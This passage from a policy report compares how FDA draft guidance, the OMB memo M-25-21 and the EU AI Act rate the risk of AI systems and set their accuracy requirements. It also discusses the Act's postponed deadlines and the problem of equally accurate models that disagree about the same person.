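The sample will almost certainly reveal a filling machine that is badly out of adjustment, so the AI system's influence is low for that kind of fault. But if a few vials leak or a nozzle sometimes clogs, the sample will usually contain only good vials. The AI system is then the only safeguard against the underfilled ones, and its influence is high. The manufacturer should therefore rate the system's influence separately for each kind of fault and test it on isolated underfilled vials as strictly as if there were no sample.

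The company also makes the first rating, and it has a financial reason to prefer a low one. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the rating and the test plan with its staff before testing starts, which gives the staff a chance to object. For some uses, though, the FDA may see the documents much later or not at all. For example, companies that use AI to process reports of side effects from drugs already on sale generally keep the documents themselves and show them to the FDA only on request, such as during an inspection.

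The draft also leaves out cybersecurity, although it tells companies to consider it. So its risk rating does not account for someone deliberately making a model fail.

### The government's rule for its own AI

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) applies a similar test to federal agencies' own use of AI. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. "Principal basis" corresponds to model influence, and "significant effect" to decision consequence. ML Strategies (2025) lists health, safety, and access to housing, credit, insurance and employment among the areas the rule covers.

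OMB's rule has only two levels, high-impact or not. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so if software scores benefit applications and a clerk approves nearly every recommendation, the agency can't avoid the rule merely by citing the clerk's review. It could still argue that the score was only one of several inputs, because OMB accepts that AI may contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. OMB leaves the agency to judge when AI's contribution amounts to a principal basis.

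OMB also lists categories of use that it presumes are high-impact unless an agency official explains in writing why a particular case is not. The agency's chief AI officer can overrule that explanation. The agency must therefore justify a lower rating, whereas a drug company starts with no presumption about its model.

Before an agency starts using high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects the results expected in real use. If a supplier won't share the model or its code, the agency can send the system test cases and examine the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* also lists continued monitoring and human oversight as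 safeguards.

Like the FDA, OMB sets no accuracy figure. An agency must have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what that level is.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these safeguards, and must stop using any high-impact AI that lacks them. Small, temporary pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must review the waiver every year. The rule does not apply to AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the safeguards.

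The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that federal AI governance may become fragmented and protect people unevenly. That is a real danger when each agency, including the FDA, has to interpret "principal basis" for itself. According to Bilodeau, the FDA's reported AI uses rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, and its staff have a language model called Elsa that can summarise reports. If a reviewer checks a summary against the full report, the summary probably isn't a principal basis for a decision about a drug. If the reviewer reads only the summary, it may well be one, even though the software and its error rate are the same.

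Agencies must publish a summary of every waiver and every decision that a listed use is not high-impact, with the reasons. This lets outsiders compare how two agencies classify similar software, which they can't do with the ratings in a drug company's files.

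## The EU's rules on accuracy in high-risk AI

The FDA lets drug companies rate the risk of their own models, and the EU also began with self-assessment. In 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published ALTAI, a checklist for developers. One question on it is whether low accuracy could have "critical, adversarial or damaging consequences".

Under the follow-up questions, the developer should check that the data are up to date, complete and representative of the environment where the system will work, monitor and document the system's accuracy, and tell users what accuracy to expect. The developer should also consider whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind it. For example, sepsis alerts could lead doctors to give antibiotics earlier, which would change the records that the next version learns from. According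 to a footnote, overall accuracy may be the wrong measure, so the developer could track false positives and false negatives.

These are good questions, but ALTAI is voluntary. It doesn't define low accuracy, and a developer who answers "yes" has no duty to act. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is binding. It defines a category of "high-risk" systems and sets accuracy requirements for them, rather than leaving developers to judge where accuracy matters.

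### How the Act selects systems

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes made in July 2026, gives the current wording of both tests.

The product test applies to goods already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts, toys and cars. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. A safety component is a part that is meant to prevent harm, or whose failure would endanger people or property.

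According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a failure can be an incorrect output, such as a false positive or false negative. For these products, the legal test therefore remains close to ALTAI's question. In the guidelines' example, software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that only plans heating times is not, because its failure would at worst cause discomfort or higher bills.

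The other test is whether the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The listed uses include filtering job applications, marking students' work and sorting emergency patients. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can add uses within the eight areas.

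A provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can claim an exemption from Annex III if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
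- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people can never be exempt.

This resembles the FDA's idea of model influence but gives less weight to human review. The European Commission argues that a reviewer does not change what a system is for, so a provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring a person to approve the output. A provider also cannot obtain it by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess the parts as one system if they jointly influence a decision. Providers still make the first judgement about whether the exemption applies, but they must document it, register the system and show their reasoning to the authorities on request.

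### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The Act gives no figure for the appropriate level, which under Article 8 depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. As Frohnapfel and colleagues point out, the Commission's request for technical standards defines accuracy broadly, as the system's capability to perform its task, and treats the share of correct outputs as only one possible measure.

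The provider has to choose an accuracy figure under Article 9, which covers risk management. It must identify the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable, overall and for each hazard. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Under Article 13, the instructions must describe the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

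Together these duties come close to the accuracy guarantee described in the first section, but one part is missing.

| Part of an accuracy guarantee | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| A limit on the error rate | The provider sets thresholds before testing (Article 9) |
| The conditions in which the limit applies | The instructions describe circumstances that could affect accuracy (Article 13) |
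| The level of confidence | Nothing explicit |

A declared accuracy figure can mislead if it is given without a confidence level. A provider that tests 100 cases and one that tests 10,000 can both report no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as 3% for the first and 0.03% for the second, at 95% confidence.

A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

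### Five systems under the Act

The table applies the Act to five of the systems from earlier sections, as if their makers offered them in the EU.

| System | High-risk? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital sepsis alerts | Probably | Article 6(1) and Annex I, Section A, as a medical device |
| General health chatbot | Disputed | Annex III, point 5(d), if its purpose includes emergency triage |
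| Police face search | Yes | Annex III, point 1(a), remote biometric identification |
| A robotaxi's driving system | Yes, but Article 15 does not apply directly | Article 2(2) and Annex I, Section B |
| Coding assistant | No | Not in Annex I or Annex III |

EU law requires an outside assessment for all but the lowest class of medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). Sepsis software that counts as a medical device will therefore usually be high-risk, although proposed changes to the device classes could alter this. The draft guidelines also class software that prioritises patients in an emergency department as high-risk under Annex III. Sepsis software used for that purpose may be high-risk on both grounds.

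Annex III covers "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The dispute over chatbots is about their intended purpose, which depends partly on the provider's promotional materials and public statements. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is a general assistant and does not replace medical care, but the European Commission considers a disclaimer insufficient if the provider's overall presentation promotes a high-risk use. It would also treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

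OpenAI's public claims about how reliably its models refer emergencies would make a disclaimer less convincing. In the company's favour, the same point of Annex III covers emergency calls and the dispatch of ambulances, which suggests that it is meant for emergency services rather than advice to people at home. Osborne Clarke, however, thinks that a chatbot that assesses how urgent a mental health crisis is and directs the response could be covered.

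Annex III clearly covers police face search, including later searches of recordings. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, a safeguard that would have applied in cases like Robert Dillon's. However, EU or national law can drop this requirement for the police if it considers the requirement disproportionate. The two people may also make the same mistake, because both see the same strong likeness.

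The Act classes a robotaxi's driving system as high-risk but leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law. Under Articles 107 and 109, the Commission must take the Act's requirements, including Article 15, into account when it adopts certain new vehicle rules. Until it adopts such rules, the Act sets no accuracy duty for the software that decides whether a robotaxi passes a school bus. Annex III also lists safety components in the management of road traffic, but that wording seems to refer to systems such as traffic signals, not individual cars.

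Coding assistants are on neither list, however much damage an invented package might do. The Commission could not easily add them, because writing software is not one of the eight areas. A general-purpose assistant that also writes code might still be high-risk because of its other uses. Even then, the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 would fit the problem poorly, because they concern attackers who alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Someone who registers an invented package name doesn't have to alter anything, since the model already recommends that name.

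### New dates and unfinished guidance

None of the accuracy duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its new date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A police force that buys face recognition software in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before Article 15 applies.

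The amendment also lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Article 15, for products already covered by safety laws that give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. They could affect medical devices, so companies that sell sepsis software do not yet know which accuracy rules they will have to follow.

The technical standards are late as well. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The standards were due in 2025, but in a 2026 paper Frohnapfel and colleagues expected results only in the second half of that year. ISO/IEC TS 4213, an international specification for measuring the performance of classification systems, has existed since 2022. A newer version will replace it, and further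 standards will cover other kinds of models.

The European Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, written before the Commission extended the consultation, found no formal timetable. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

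### Is "appropriate" flexible or vague?

The main argument for Article 15's wording is that no single accuracy figure would suit every system. Frohnapfel and colleagues note that software that predicts skin cancer may need to avoid false negatives above all, while software that filters job applications needs to avoid disadvantaging protected groups. A fixed figure would also go out of date if the state of the art improved.

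The drawback is that the provider chooses the metric, the threshold and the test. For example, Epic's information sheet for version 1 of its sepsis model gave a range for the AUROC. A similar statement might satisfy the duty to declare accuracy because it gives a metric and a level, but hospitals could not work out from it how many alerts would be false. To object, an authority would have to show that the level was inappropriate without any agreed level to compare it with.

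Standards could solve part of this problem without setting a required accuracy figure for every product. They could require providers to report each warning system's sensitivity, specificity and share of alerts that are correct, at the recommended threshold and for a stated base rate. Buyers could then compare products and estimate the results for their own patients. Someone would still have to decide how many missed cases are acceptable, because measurement alone can't settle that judgement about harm.

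### Sorting by use or by operating condition

The Act sorts systems by their use, whereas many of the failures in earlier sections depended on conditions such as low sun or a stopped school bus. Sorting by use is practical because a company can look up its system's use before it has any test data, and it can't escape the rules by reporting good average accuracy. Sorting by condition would require knowledge that companies often gain only after something has gone wrong.

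The Act's approach is weak when a use is mostly harmless but includes a few dangerous conditions. Most questions to a general chatbot carry little risk, but a small share come from people with chest pain. The Act has no category for a system that is dangerous in 1% of its uses. If the chatbot counts as high-risk, its provider takes on the full set of duties because of that small share. If it doesn't, nobody has a duty under the Act's accuracy rules to examine the dangerous uses.

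Once a system is in the high-risk category, its conditions of use matter. The Act defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use", which is close to an operational design domain. Under Article 10, the test data must reflect the setting where people will use the system. Article 9 is the strongest legal basis for separate error limits for different conditions, because it requires the provider to judge the risk from each hazard acceptable. Even if a system's average error rate looks appropriate, the provider would have to justify a much higher rate in fog.

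### When equally good models disagree

Even a separate limit for every group may not protect a particular person. Suppose two models each decide 1,000 job applications correctly 90% of the time. Each makes 100 mistakes. If the two models make their mistakes on different applicants, the results for 200 people depend on which model the employer bought. This is called predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that it conflicts with the Act and propose a way to measure it.

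Their method is to train many models of similar accuracy and compare their answers for each person:

conflict ratio = number of models in the minority / total number of models

If 120 of 200 models accept an applicant and 80 reject her, the conflict ratio is 80/200, or 0.4. It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. A second measure, δ-ambiguity, is the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. An employer could send applications with a high conflict ratio to a person, which is a form of abstention.

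How much conflict a developer finds depends on how they create the models. The researchers made artificial data in which half of the cases had random labels, so no model could do better than guess on those cases, and the correct conflict ratio was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 models on the same data and varied only the models' settings, they missed much of the conflict. When they trained 200 models, each on a different random sample of the data, they got close to 0.5. Tests on US census survey data also found more conflict when the training data varied.

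The researchers counted a model as comparable if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which was about 78%. That margin probably makes the problem look larger than it is. It would include a model with 69% accuracy, which few employers would consider as good as the best one. A narrower margin would exclude the weaker models and probably reduce the disagreement.

Frohnapfel and colleagues base their legal argument on two passages in the Act. The provider's technical documentation must include the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", and the instructions must include similar information "when appropriate". They read "specific persons" as individuals. This is possible, but a provider usually cannot know whom its customers will assess. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that providers give customers a tool to calculate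 each person's conflict ratio. They also accept that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of the customers.

Models trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, so a low conflict ratio doesn't prove that a decision is right. If retrained versions of the first section's chest X-ray model also answered "no" for nearly everyone in its weakest group, the conflict ratio there would be low even though they all missed the same patients. The ratio can identify some unreliable decisions, but it can't replace testing against the correct answers. It is also impractical for a large language model, because retraining one 200 times would be far too expensive.

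### The case for and against the delay

Supporters of the delay can argue that the original date of 2 August 2026 would have left companies little or no time to apply standards that were not expected before the middle of that year. Companies would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant and risk a fine if they guessed wrong. Good evidence also takes time to collect, since a low error limit can require thousands of test cases for each condition.

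However, the most important duties do not depend on a standard. A company can already set an error limit, test its system and tell customers the result. The delay matters most where no other law requires such evidence. Cars and most medical devices need outside approval with or without the AI Act, but police facial recognition software generally does not.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because every system sold during the extra 16 months for Annex III uses will be exempt until its design changes significantly or, for public authorities, until 2030. The new dates apply even if the standards are not ready, in which case lawmakers could face pressure to postpone again.

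Lawmakers could more easily have defended a narrower delay that postponed the duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy but kept the original date for declaring the level a system does reach. The declared figures would have been hard to compare without common standards, but hospitals and police forces could still have checked them against their own results.
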